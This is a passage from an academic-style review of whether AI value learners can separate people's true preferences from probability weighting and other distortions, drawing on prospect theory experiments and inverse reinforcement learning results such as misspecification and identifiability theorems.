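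Part of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Economists usually use it for whatever a person chooses, but Oprea reserves it for what would be good for her. In his sense, his abstract says that the probability weights are mistakes, which Wakker also believes, but it can seem to deny that people weight probabilities if the word is read in the usual way. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says that he was offering evidence about what prospect theory describes, not rejecting it as a description of behaviour.

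Wakker's reading fits the case for correction and the formulas he published with Bleichrodt and Pinto. But he also notes that risk differs from other complicated options because only one outcome of a lottery will happen. This is the usual reason for thinking that rationality requires independence. A mirror pays out every box, so people's answers about mirrors can't show whether they accept that reason.

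### People's doubts about their own valuations

A system could also look for errors by asking people how sure they are of their answers. Cognitive uncertainty is a person's doubt about whether the value she has stated is the right one for her, as distinct from her doubt about how the lottery will turn out. As Oprea recounts, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber showed in 2023 that cognitive uncertainty can produce the fourfold pattern, because people who are unsure of their calculation move their answer towards some default. Enke and Graeber measured this uncertainty directly and also made problems harder on purpose. They traced much of probability weighting to it, along with some common mistakes in forecasting and in updating beliefs.

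A simple version shows the mechanism. Let c be how far a person moves from the stated probability p towards a default d. The weight her answers imply is

w(p) = (1 − c)p + cd.

If the default is an even chance and c is 0.2, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.18 and a 90% chance gets 0.82. With more doubt, say c = 0.4, the weights are 0.26 and 0.74. So people who are less sure of their answers should respond less to the probabilities. In Oprea's experiment, those who thought they had probably chosen badly showed stronger patterns in both lotteries and mirrors.

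The first pair of weights is the same as in the group where one person in five answers at random. The other four people in that group have undistorted values, and the question cannot reveal the values of the one who answers at random. Here, everyone shifts their answer slightly. A learner that has only the group's averages cannot tell the two cases apart.

Bernheim and colleagues found that when people are asked how confident they are in a risky choice, they often answer about how the gamble will turn out. In their study, 600 people explained why they had been less than fully confident in particular risky choices. In 50% of cases, the main reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. The main reason pointed to a possible error, such as using a shortcut or not understanding the options well, in only 22% of cases, compared with 52% for riskless choices. A more precise wording, taken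 from later work by Enke and colleagues, raised the share of reasons that pointed to an error in risky choices only to 38%.

Their data also fit the mechanism poorly in the risky tasks. Less confident people responded more strongly to changes in the sums and probabilities, when the mechanism implies they should have responded more weakly. These people were choosing between two options, not naming a price, so this is not a direct test of Enke and Graeber's result. But it does mean that a learner should not discount an answer merely because the person sounded unsure, and would have to find out what the person was unsure about.

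### Thinking through each contingency

Savage compared his options ticket by ticket, and many people may violate independence because they never do this. *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle* (Esponda and Vespa, 2023) tested this with 1,164 students. In one problem, the students chose between $4 for sure and an 80% chance of $5.30, and then between a 15% chance of $4 and a 12% chance of $5.30. The second choice involved a jar with 85 blue balls that paid nothing under either option. Some students saw the problem in this form. The experimenters told others that a blue ball would pay nothing and asked which option they wanted if the ball was not blue. These students still chose before the draw, so they faced the same decision.

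The table gives the share of students who reversed their preference or, in the voting problem, chose the worse option.

| Problem | Usual wording | Asked about the case that matters |
|---|---|---|
| $4 or a chance of $5.30 | 50.0% | 25.4% |
| Allais's choices, imaginary millions | 19.1% | 28.6% |
| Allais's choices, real $10 and $20 | 39.6% | 41.7% |
| Bets with unknown chances | 57.7% | 27.8% |
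| Voting | 84.8% | 46.0% |

The voting problem shows most clearly that people can fail to think a problem through, because it has a right answer. A ball is drawn from a jar of seven white balls and three black ones. If it is white, two computers both vote white. If it is black, one votes white and the other black. A student who doesn't know the colour also votes, and earns $5 if the majority names it correctly. Her vote can only matter when the ball is black, so she should vote black. Most students voted white, and asking them to imagine the case in which their vote counted made the mistake nearly half as common.

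Esponda and Vespa pointed out to people that only one case mattered, both in the voting problem and in the bets with unknown chances, but this produced no significant improvement. To improve, people had to put themselves in that case and choose from there.

The new wording removes half of the reversals in the $4 problem, but those reversals may not be errors of the same kind. The wording may work by drawing attention away from the 85 blue balls, which Allais thought a person could reasonably take into account. Since the problem has no right answer, the experiment cannot show which wording brings out what people really want. More individuals chose the same way in both problems under the new wording, but the overall share who picked each option did not change significantly, so a learner that fitted only the totals would have missed the effect.

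Violations persisted more in Allais's own problem. Neither difference in the table is statistically significant, although reversals fell in a longer version of the experiment that included real prizes of up to $50. The experimenters had lined up the outcomes ball by ball in both wordings, so everyone could see the comparison that had persuaded Savage. Of 131 students who saw both wordings, about 20% went from violating the axiom to satisfying it in Allais's problem, and 11% went the other way. A system that used the second wording to correct its data would therefore introduce new violations as well as remove existing ones.

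### What a learner may infer from a mirror

Suppose a system asks the woman what her 10% chance of $100 and its mirror could each pay, and then asks her to value both. If she says the mirror might pay $100 or nothing, she has mistaken it for a lottery. The system then can't learn anything about her weights from equal valuations, and it should explain the mirror again or drop the question.

If she understands the mirror and still values it at $18.60, the system has no good reason to buy the lottery ticket for her at $15. Her answer came from how she deals with boxes, and the ticket returns only $10 on average. The system no longer has evidence about her attitude to this gamble, so it should not conclude that she is indifferent to risk. It needs another kind of evidence, such as simple choices between two options or her own reasons for them.

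If she values the mirror at $10 and the lottery at $18.60, her weight depends on the risk, and the case for respecting it is much stronger. Some of the $8.60 could still be error, because chance makes problems harder. Oprea cites experiments by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa in which people bid too much for an object of uncertain value. When the object was worth its average value for certain, overbidding was 20 percentage points less common. So if she values the mirror at $14, the learner should treat the remaining $4.60 as roughly the most that a taste for long shots could explain.

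People will differ in which of these answers they give. A designer who read Oprea's 97% as a fact about everyone would remove the weights of the 14% who showed the patterns only when there was risk. An average weight of 0.18 for a 10% chance might come from a few people who answer at random, from many who shade their answers towards an even chance, or from a minority who love long shots. To tell these apart, the learner has to ask each person the same questions more than once. Random answers will change from one occasion to the next, while shading and a taste for long shots will persist. The learner can then use the mirror to distinguish between those two, since only people who shade their answers will overvalue it.

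## Whether prospect theory describes people well enough to learn from

Repeating questions and pricing mirrors can help a learner decide which of a person's answers to trust, but the learner still needs a formula to turn those answers into values. Designers usually choose cumulative prospect theory, often with the 1992 parameters. That formula could fail on lotteries unlike the ones Kahneman and Tversky studied, even if people do depart from expected utility in the ways they described.

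### Replicating the original choices

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. Sixteen of these questions had produced a clear majority in 1979. In the pooled data, 15 of the 16 again produced a clear majority for the same option, and the other split people almost evenly. Within single countries, 81% of the possible effects were significant in the original direction.

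The study supports the direction of the patterns better than their size. In 77% of cases the effect was smaller than in 1979. Effects also varied more between countries than chance would explain, and they varied much more between questions. The least reliable question replicated in only 15% of countries and the most reliable in all of them. No demographic variable consistently predicted what people chose, so a learner cannot infer someone's parameters from their age or sex. Ruggeri and colleagues also cite another large replication, in which no individual showed all nine of the patterns tested. A learner that gives everyone the median parameters will therefore attribute to many people distortions they do not have.

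Allais's own pattern looks less secure. In 2022 the economists Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed the experiments on it and called it fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. The reverse pattern is more likely when the risky lottery splits its probability equally between its best and worst outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky's questions also offered hypothetical prizes, many of them large, so repeating those questions tells us little about choices over ordinary sums.

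McGranaghan and colleagues tested in a 2024 paper whether the certainty effect reflects a preference or only the noise that can shrink a majority. They asked people to name an amount that would make two options equally good, once with the original probabilities and once with the smaller ones. Under expected utility the two amounts should match on average, even if people make errors, as long as the errors raise answers as often as they lower them. Among 900 people online, they found no systematic preference of the kind the certainty effect implies. Noise cannot explain the full reversal of 1981, and people may use a different method to name amounts than to choose. But a learner that attributes every shrinking majority to probability weights will infer those weights even for people whose choices are only noisy.

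### Whether an outcome's weight depends on its rank

Most of the classic questions involve lotteries with a single prize. The 1979 and 1992 versions of prospect theory both give that prize a weight of w(p), so the replications cannot show whether weights depend on rank. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested this with three-outcome lotteries in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*.

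Take a lottery with a 30% chance of $24, a 30% chance of $18 and a 40% chance of some other amount X. Now raise the $24 to $29. The test asks how much we can then take off the $18 before the person stops preferring the new lottery. Call this reduction k. If utility is roughly linear over such small changes,

k / 5 = (weight of the $24) / (weight of the $18).

The value of k does not depend on X under expected utility or under a theory in which each outcome's weight depends only on its own probability. Under rank-dependent utility, k jumps when X passes $24 or $18, because that sum then changes rank.

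For the woman who values every dollar equally, k should almost double when X falls from $31 to $22. When X is $31, the $24 is the middle outcome and has a weight of w(0.7) − w(0.4), or 0.164. The $18 is the worst outcome and has a weight of 0.466, so k is 5 × 0.164/0.466, or $1.76. When X is $22, the $24 is the best outcome, and its weight rises to w(0.3), or 0.318.

With standard parameters, the theory predicted that k would change by between 22% and 46%, depending on the probabilities, but in people's actual answers it changed by between −3% and 3%. Their answers did change when the experimenters altered the probabilities and kept the ranks fixed, so people were not ignoring the probabilities. Those changes implied a clearly curved weighting function over the same range where the nearly constant k implied a straight one. Cumulative prospect theory cannot account for both results.

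Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test and added a case in which X is the worst outcome. The table compares the woman's answers with the averages from the version closest to the original.

| X | Rank of the $24 | Rank of the $18 | k for the woman | Average k in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $31 | Middle | Worst | $1.76 | $4.35 |
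| $22 | Best | Worst | $3.41 | $4.27 |
| $3 | Best | Middle | $10.24 | $4.25 |

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* that the experiment had captured rules of thumb instead of preferences. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, Wakker (2023) argued that people had little reason to think, because they had to make hundreds of choices between options that differed by a few dollars. He added that the display made it easy to ignore X, which was the same in both lotteries, and that someone who ignores X cannot respond to its rank. In 2007 Wakker and two colleagues had used a similar test in which they raised outcomes by at least €20. They mostly found support for rank dependence, though some weights changed when the ranks had not.

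Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger answered several of these objections in their 2022 experiment. Across its seven versions, they multiplied the sums by up to 16, used as few as nine decisions instead of 585, and changed X by $1 in one of the lotteries so that the two lotteries had no amount in common. On average, k still barely depended on rank. In one version with real payments, where the $24 had become $96 and the increase was $20, k changed by about 15% when X passed $96, but in the direction opposite to the prediction. Bernheim and Sprenger published a further reply in 2023, which Wakker (2024) disputes.

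Low stakes and fatigue now seem unlikely to explain the result, especially as the same people responded to changes in probability. But nobody has a satisfactory replacement for rank-dependent weights. Weights that ignore rank can give a lottery a value far above its best prize. In an example from Wakker, a lottery with 99 equally likely prizes just above $1 is valued at $6.90 with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters. Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports rank dependence. Bernheim and Sprenger cite a study of share prices which found that investors seem to overpay for shares with a few very high past returns. Rank-dependent weights can explain this, but weights that ignore rank would be the same for each of 60 equally likely monthly returns.

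Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people dislike lotteries with many outcomes because they are harder to understand. In another of their experiments, people valued a lottery less when one of its prizes was split into two slightly different prizes, each with half the original probability. For these lotteries, weights that ignore rank predict that people would value the split lottery more, and rank-dependent weights predict almost no change. The certainty effect could then be an extreme case of the same dislike, since a sure thing has only one outcome. Wakker replies that economists have already tried theories that depend on the number of outcomes, without success.

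This dispute matters to anyone who wants to respect a person's weights. Buchak's defence applies to people who give the worst cases extra weight because they are the worst. If people instead avoid lotteries because they find them confusing, a system that understands the lottery has less reason to avoid it for them. The dispute also affects Tung and colleagues' robot, which compares actions with 50 equally likely outcomes. Without rank dependence, the weights would be equal across gains and equal across losses, so the weighting functions could only change how much losses count relative to gains.

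Prospect theory's account of losses is uncertain too. Experimenters rarely take people's own money, so they usually give people a sum and deduct any losses from it. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, found that most of their subjects combined the losses with the sum they were given. Someone who does this sees a $10 loss from a $50 gift as a $40 gain, and an AI system that treats it as a loss will misread the choice.

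### Risks that people learn from experience

In all these experiments, people read the probabilities before they chose. A driver or a cook has to learn them from experience, and many value learners rely on demonstrations by such people. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared the two situations. Some people read descriptions of two lotteries. Others could press two buttons as often as they liked to see what each lottery paid, and then chose one to play for real.

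People chose between 3 points for sure and an 80% chance of 4 points. Of those who read a description of the options, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned about them by sampling. When the gamble was instead a 10% chance of 32 points, 48% of those who read the description chose it, compared with 20% of those who sampled. People who learned from experience thus acted as if they gave too little weight to the rarer outcome, whether it was good or bad.

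The gap arises partly because small samples often leave out rare events. People typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in total. Someone who tries a lottery seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing a prize with a 10% probability. Later studies found that the gap shrinks when people see a representative sample, but does not always disappear.

A learner can then do worse with the standard weights than with none. In the earlier example, the quick route has a utility of 0.20 in 49 runs out of 50 and −0.60 when the robot bumps into somebody, while the slow route always has a utility of 0.15. A person who has taken the quick route 20 times has a 67% chance of never having seen a collision, so they may well choose it because they think it is safe. A learner that assumes the person has the 1992 parameters and knows about the 2% risk can explain the choice only by giving a collision a utility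 above −0.15, at most a quarter as bad as it really is. A learner that assumes expected utility would conclude only that the collision's utility is above −2.3, which is true. Both learners are wrong about what the person knows, but overweighting the 2% makes that mistake much more harmful.

A designer could reduce the problem by recording what the demonstrator has seen and by fitting described and experienced choices separately. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues concluded in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries* that choices from descriptions depend more on culture than choices from experience do. Parameters from lottery questions in one country may therefore be a poor guide to what people do in other countries or after practice.

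### Models fitted to thousands of problems

A typical experiment uses a few dozen lotteries, which is too few to rule out many formulas. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study of almost 10,000 choice problems. They used neural networks to find the best-fitting curves for each kind of theory, so that a theory could not fail just because someone had picked the wrong equation for w or u. Prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility, but a more flexible network did better than both by letting the value of an outcome and the weight of a probability depend on the rest of the choice problem.

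The result suggests that prospect theory summarizes people's choices well but has a limit that better parameters cannot remove. If a person weights probabilities one way when the alternative is a sure thing and another way when it is a gamble, there is no single weighting function w for the learner to find. Wakker notes that weights that ignore rank may predict as well as rank-dependent ones for problems like these, which have few outcomes. Success on such a dataset therefore gives little assurance that a model will predict choices between lotteries with 50 outcomes.

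In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented a more general predictor called Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in almost every experiment. Predicting choices is enough for a robot that only has to keep out of someone's way, but not for a system that has to choose for them. If the model predicts that the woman will pay $7 for the ticket that returns $4.20, the prediction does not show how much of the $7 comes from her desire for the prize. A large model can still serve as a benchmark. If it predicts a person's choices much better than the learner's formula does, the formula is missing a systematic pattern in those choices.

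### How much an inaccurate model matters

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know how much its errors affect the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in the worst case a tiny error in the model can produce a huge error in the inferred values.

Their construction begins with an action the learner has observed. Imagine a person who behaves just as the learner's model assumes, with one exception. If this person had certain extreme values, they would be a billion times more likely to take an action almost identical to the observed one. The exception covers such a narrow range of actions that the person and the model hardly differ overall. But if the person takes that action, it is overwhelming evidence of the extreme values, and the learner will miss it.

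Real people are unlikely to have a quirk in exactly the place where the learner happens to look. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of the probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the values. Roughly, as someone comes to value a thing more, an action that has started to become less likely does not become more likely again. Write θ for the true values and θ̂ for the learner's estimate. Then

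average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger when the probability of an action depends more sharply on the values. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error, so improving the model reliably helps.

A good fit to the data does not guarantee a small D. The learner with the S-shaped curve fitted the woman's three answers perfectly but got her utilities wrong. D, the error in the theorem, compares her behaviour with what the model would predict if it already had her true values. With those values, expected utility predicts she will pay $10 for a 10% chance of $100, but she pays $18.60.

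Hong and colleagues then tested how quickly errors in the inferred values grow as the learner's model of behaviour becomes less accurate. In one test, simulated people crossed a grid where 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, and they underestimated this risk, as inexperienced people might. In another, ten real people steered a simulated spacecraft and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a model to imitate these people and used it as the demonstrator. They then gradually moved the learner's model of behaviour towards it. In both tests, smaller errors in the learner's model went with smaller errors in the inferred values, without sudden jumps. Neither test involved probability weighting or loss aversion.

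Chan and colleagues simulated several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and a simple form of loss aversion, but not probability weighting. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed people were noisily rational. This is encouraging for a designer who has to start from the 1992 parameters, but less reassuring about rank dependence, where the kind of model is itself in doubt. In the only comparison where the learner assumed the wrong kind of bias, it mistook one form of short-sightedness for another and still did better than the learner that assumed noisy rationality.

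Biases can even make people's behaviour more informative about their values. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they valued, so the learner learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their values. In the first set of simulations, loss aversion was the only bias that never made behaviour more informative than fully rational behaviour.

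*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows exactly when a learner can safely assume that people are noisily rational. Even if that assumption is false, a learner with unlimited data will still identify the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other in every situation. The learner will also rank all the other courses of action correctly only if it is wrong about nothing except β, the parameter that sets how noisy the person's choices are.

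The woman fails the weaker condition. Offered $15 or a ticket with a 10% chance of $100, she will usually take the ticket, although the $15 has the higher expected utility. If her probability weights are part of what she wants, the ticket is the better choice for her. But Skalse and Abate define the best action as the one with the highest expected total reward, which excludes such weights. Their condition therefore defines safety on the assumption that her choices should be corrected.

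*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, shows that for the standard models, a small mistake about probabilities can lead to a large mistake about values. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Values of 1,000 and −1,000 average zero, as do 0 and 0, so the person's behaviour cannot distinguish the two pairs. If the probabilities are really 51% and 49%, the first pair averages 20, which could change what the person should do. The same problem arises if the person acts on different odds from those the learner assumes, whether because of probability weighting or limited experience.

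These results concern what a designer can guarantee for every conceivable set of values, including absurd ones that assign 1,000 and −1,000 to two ordinary outcomes. A learner that considers only plausible values is in a better position. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in behaviour can make the standard models infer the wrong values, but their proof depends on people being almost indifferent between everything they could do, a case Skalse and Abate consider unlikely. Still, people are often nearly indifferent in a single choice, such as one between a safe route and a slightly faster one. An error there does the person little harm, but it can harm them a great deal if the learner uses the inferred values in decisions with much higher stakes.

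## Whether choices alone can separate values from distortions

Even with an accurate formula and unlimited data, a learner would have to determine how much of the woman's behaviour comes from the value she puts on money and how much from her probability weights. It would also have to determine whether the weights are a mistake. Her choices can reveal how large the weights are if they cover the right lotteries and the learner assumes the right kind of model, but they cannot show on their own that the weights are a mistake.

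### Telling utility from probability weights

The learner with the S-shaped curve asked the woman only about chances of winning $100. If she values a chance p of $100 at c, rank-dependent utility implies that u(c) = w(p)u(100), so the learner can fit her answers by adjusting either the utility function u or the probability weighting function w. Her answer about a different prize rules out expected utility. The S-shaped curve predicts that she would value an even chance of $50 at about $33, but she values it at $21.

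This still does not reveal her utility function. A man whose utility is the square root of money and whose weights are the square roots of hers would give the same answer as her to every question about a lottery with a single prize. To him, a chance p of x dollars is worth √w(p) × √x and a sure c dollars is worth √c, so he too finds them equally good when c = w(p)x. Their answers differ when a lottery has two prizes. She values an even chance of $100 or $50 at $71, and he values it at about $80. Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method also relies on lotteries that pay something either way.

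*Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) shows more generally that if the lotteries vary enough, any one of certainty equivalents, prices or simple choices determines the model's coefficients, apart from the zero and unit of utility. The same data can test which theory fits. Expected utility requires weights that behave like probabilities and do not depend on the utilities. Rank-dependent utility requires a single increasing function that produces all the weights from the ranked probabilities.

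However, a learner never has unlimited data. *Recovering utility* (2023) argues that even when only one utility function could represent a person's full preferences, the learner may not find it from a finite set of choices. The learner also needs to assume something else, such as that people prefer more to less. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) proves that pooling many people's choices can reveal how preferences vary across a population under expected utility and one generalisation of it, but does not consider rank-dependent utility.

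### What people's actions reveal about risk

Many value learners watch people act instead of asking them about lotteries. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli work out what such a learner can discover about attitudes to risk. In their model, a person takes a fixed number of steps and receives a reward at each one. The person follows the plan that maximises the expected value of U(G), where G is the total reward and U is an increasing utility function. The learner knows the rewards and has to find U.

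If the result of every action is certain, each plan leads to a single total, and anyone with an increasing U picks the plan with the highest total. A cautious person and a reckless one then behave identically, so the learner cannot infer anything about their attitudes to risk.

Chance makes behaviour more informative, but a single environment still leaves many utility functions possible. In one of the paper's examples, converted to euros, a person prefers equal chances of €0, €25, €75 and €100 to an even chance of €25 or €75. If €0 has a utility of 0, this shows only that €100 is worth at least as much to the person as €25 and €75 together. If €100 has a utility of 1 and €25 has a utility of 0.005, the utility of €75 could be 0.01 or 0.50. Changing the alternative to a 30% chance of €100, which is worth 0.30, would distinguish these two possibilities. If €75 has a utility of 0.01, the original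 gamble is worth about 0.25 and the person should switch. If €75 has a utility of 0.50, the original gamble is worth about 0.38 and the person should keep it.

Most learners would pick one of the possible utility functions and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. If these two utility functions were the only candidates, the worst-case loss would be 0.08 for switching and 0.05 for keeping the gamble, so the learner should keep it. The worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for this decision. If it is too high, the learner should collect more data before acting.

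Watching the person in several environments narrows the possibilities. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner that saw every best plan in every possible environment could determine U exactly. Their proof constructs environments that amount to standard gambles, the questions that health researchers use to measure utility. This works for people who maximise expected utility. But for the woman, whose real utility for $42.10 is 0.42, a standard gamble would give 0.5 if only her probability weights affected her answer, and 0.7 if she were also loss-averse.

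A small experiment with 15 members of the researchers' laboratory suggests that the problem also arises in practice. Participants said what they would do at each point in a five-step game for money, and ten of them chose different actions in the same situation depending on how much they had already won. Judged by the utilities from their answers to standard-gamble questions, their plans fell on average 22% short of the best possible plan. The shortfall was only 13% when the researchers assumed that everyone's utility was the square root of money. The researchers suggest that people cannot apply their utilities for single gambles to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may fit only this game. For three participants, cautious, neutral and risk-loving utility functions all fitted to within about 1%.

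More environments would not help the model represent Allais's choices. A person who has won nothing so far faces the same four lotteries over total reward, and no U makes both A better than B and D better than C. This holds even if choices can depend on earlier winnings, because the model still ranks lotteries over the final total by expected utility.

### The same behaviour from different values

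Skalse and Abate point out that under most models of behaviour, several sets of rewards fit the same actions. Observing behaviour in more environments can reduce this ambiguity if the model of behaviour is right. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an ambiguity that more observation may not reduce, because the learner does not know how rational the person is.

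They represent a person as a reward function R, which expresses what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. A learner can observe only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if it knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function could fit that behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce the same behaviour regardless. An earlier theorem they cite implies that, whatever the learner then does, its loss under some reward function would be at least half the maximum possible loss.

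Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two rival explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program contains enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Some absurd explanations come close to this limit, such as that the person wants nothing and acts purely from habit, or wants only to do exactly what they are already doing. A believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally but do not prove it.

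This argument may be too strong, since simplicity seems to help physicists divide the causes of events between laws and starting conditions. Perhaps a better measure of simplicity would rule out explanations in which people want nothing. It would also have to rule out explanations in which a person wants the opposite and acts against what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that reversing both parts of any explanation in this way produces the same behaviour and makes the program hardly any longer.

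No designer would build a learner that inferred that the woman hated money. The result matters more for Allais's choices, because people who have thought carefully about them defend several explanations.

### Three readings of one Allais chooser

Suppose someone who values $5 million 1.25 times as much as $1 million takes the sure million in the first problem and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. Her choices fit Tversky and Kahneman's weights. She might be misjudging the chances, so that a 1% risk looks much larger to her than it is. She might instead judge the chances correctly and value security, in which case the same weights are her risk function in Buchak's sense.

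Or she might weight the chances accurately and dread the regret of ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed million. If the utility of $1 million is 1, a regret of 2 is enough to explain both choices. What a system should choose for her depends on which reading is right:

| Reading of her choices | First problem, if she will know what she gave up | First problem, if she will never know | Second problem |
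|---|---|---|---|
| She misjudges the chances | B | B | D |
| She values security | A | A | D |
| She dreads regret | A | B | D |

With accurate probabilities and no regret, lottery B is worth 1.015 to her and the sure million is worth 1. Her probability weights alone reduce B's value to 0.96, and regret alone reduces it to 0.995.

Observing more choices could test the regret reading. If only losing a guaranteed prize causes regret, then regret cannot explain people's choices in Morlat's guillotine problem, where nothing is guaranteed. A defender of the regret reading could redescribe the outcomes again, but would then lose the ability to predict new choices.

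Misjudged chances and a desire for security are harder to tell apart. Both explanations use the same formula with the same numbers, so they predict the same choice between any two lotteries. A learner could therefore estimate her weights perfectly and still not know whether to take the million for her.

### Assumptions that could settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Most people would accept, for example, that rewording a question does not change what someone wants. This assumption allows a learner to treat many shifts in the reference point as errors, but it does not help the learner judge weights that stay the same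 under every wording.

Stronger assumptions about how people choose let an AI system infer more from their choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the system assumes only that the person's average performance approaches the best possible, it can learn which action they prefer in each situation but nothing general about how they rank the others. If it assumes noisy rationality, it can estimate the person's rewards with a guaranteed limit on the error. But the paper notes that noisy rationality ignores the limits on human reasoning, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every action.

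Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner would then excuse some mistakes and give more weight to choices people make after longer thought. If someone still chose A and D after an hour's thought, this assumption would favour the reading that she values security. Armstrong and Mindermann are less optimistic. They think it would be extremely difficult in practice to work out which biases are efficient. They also think that explaining biases by the environments people evolved in would assume that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

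*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the designer already knows the rewards or can label them, and training a system on it to infer rewards. For the woman, such tasks could include Oprea's boxes that pay their average for certain, where we know the right answer. But a learner that used them to correct her lottery choices would have to assume that she makes the same errors when there is risk. The designer cannot label Allais's problems in the same way, because people disagree about the right answer.

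### Evidence beyond the choices

The system can then ask the person for her reasons. If she says she took the sure million because the chance of getting nothing was about one in ten, she has misjudged a 1% risk. If she knows that the risk is 1% and says that no prize would make her give up a guaranteed million, she probably values security. Her answers are behaviour, so the theorem about planners and rewards applies to them too. To learn from them, the system has to assume that she usually knows her reasons and reports them honestly. This is a much weaker assumption than expected utility, and we rely on it whenever we ask people what they want.

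Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on people's judgements of their own rationality. They cite Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment, in which people disagreed and some changed their minds. That result is a good reason not to treat a person's judgement of her own rationality as conclusive, but a weaker reason to doubt her when she says she understood the risk.

Another kind of evidence is how someone reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. Examining an Allais chooser's brain might similarly show whether they represent a 1% risk as 1% or as something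 larger. But nothing in a brain is labelled as a probability or a value, so interpreting what we found would require further assumptions.

Response times are much easier to record. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use them in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* to estimate the average preference of many anonymous people. They assume that each person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, and that the evidence builds up at a rate equal to the difference in utility between the options. Under this model, people tend to choose faster when their preferences are stronger.

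To see why this helps, suppose seven people in ten prefer one chatbot answer by 1 unit of utility, and the other three prefer a different answer by 3 units. The second answer is better on average, but with a threshold of 1, about 62% of choices favour the first. A learner using choices alone would favour the wrong answer, but the people with the stronger preference decide in less than half the time the others take. Echenique and colleagues found that their method avoided a bias that remained when they used choices alone, both on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later rewards.

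Response times do not show whether a preference is a mistake. Someone may take the sure million quickly because security matters a lot to her, or because she follows a simple rule of avoiding risk. In the model, her speed reflects whatever drives her choice, including any distortion. A designer who treats all of that as her utility has already assumed that her choices express what she wants.

A learner could also rely on choices people make when the options are presented more clearly. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) develops a model in which framing an option adds to its appeal and people choose by utility alone when nothing is framed. Even in this model, unframed choices reveal only which option has the highest utility, not how the others compare. It is also unclear which presentation of Allais's problems is free of framing. Savage's tickets draw attention to the outcomes that differ,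 and a plain list of prizes and chances makes the guaranteed million stand out.

A designer could judge ways of presenting lotteries by a standard that both Savage and Allais accept, such as how rarely people choose a dominated lottery. In the Bonn experiment, people chose dominated lotteries less often when outcomes were shown in plain lists than when they were matched up, and most people who clearly violated branch independence with the lists stood by their violations. But someone can avoid dominated lotteries and still misunderstand other things, so a learner should treat avoiding them as evidence of understanding rather than proof.

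### Who decides what counts as a distortion

If choices cannot show which departures from expected utility are errors, somebody has to decide, and that person may have an interest in the answer. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask whether developers who train AI systems on feedback from many people should correct it for psychological effects. Such correction seems to presuppose that people have "true" values which those effects obscure, and they ask whether such values correspond to anything real. They also ask whether correction might remove valuable information, and whether someone could abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

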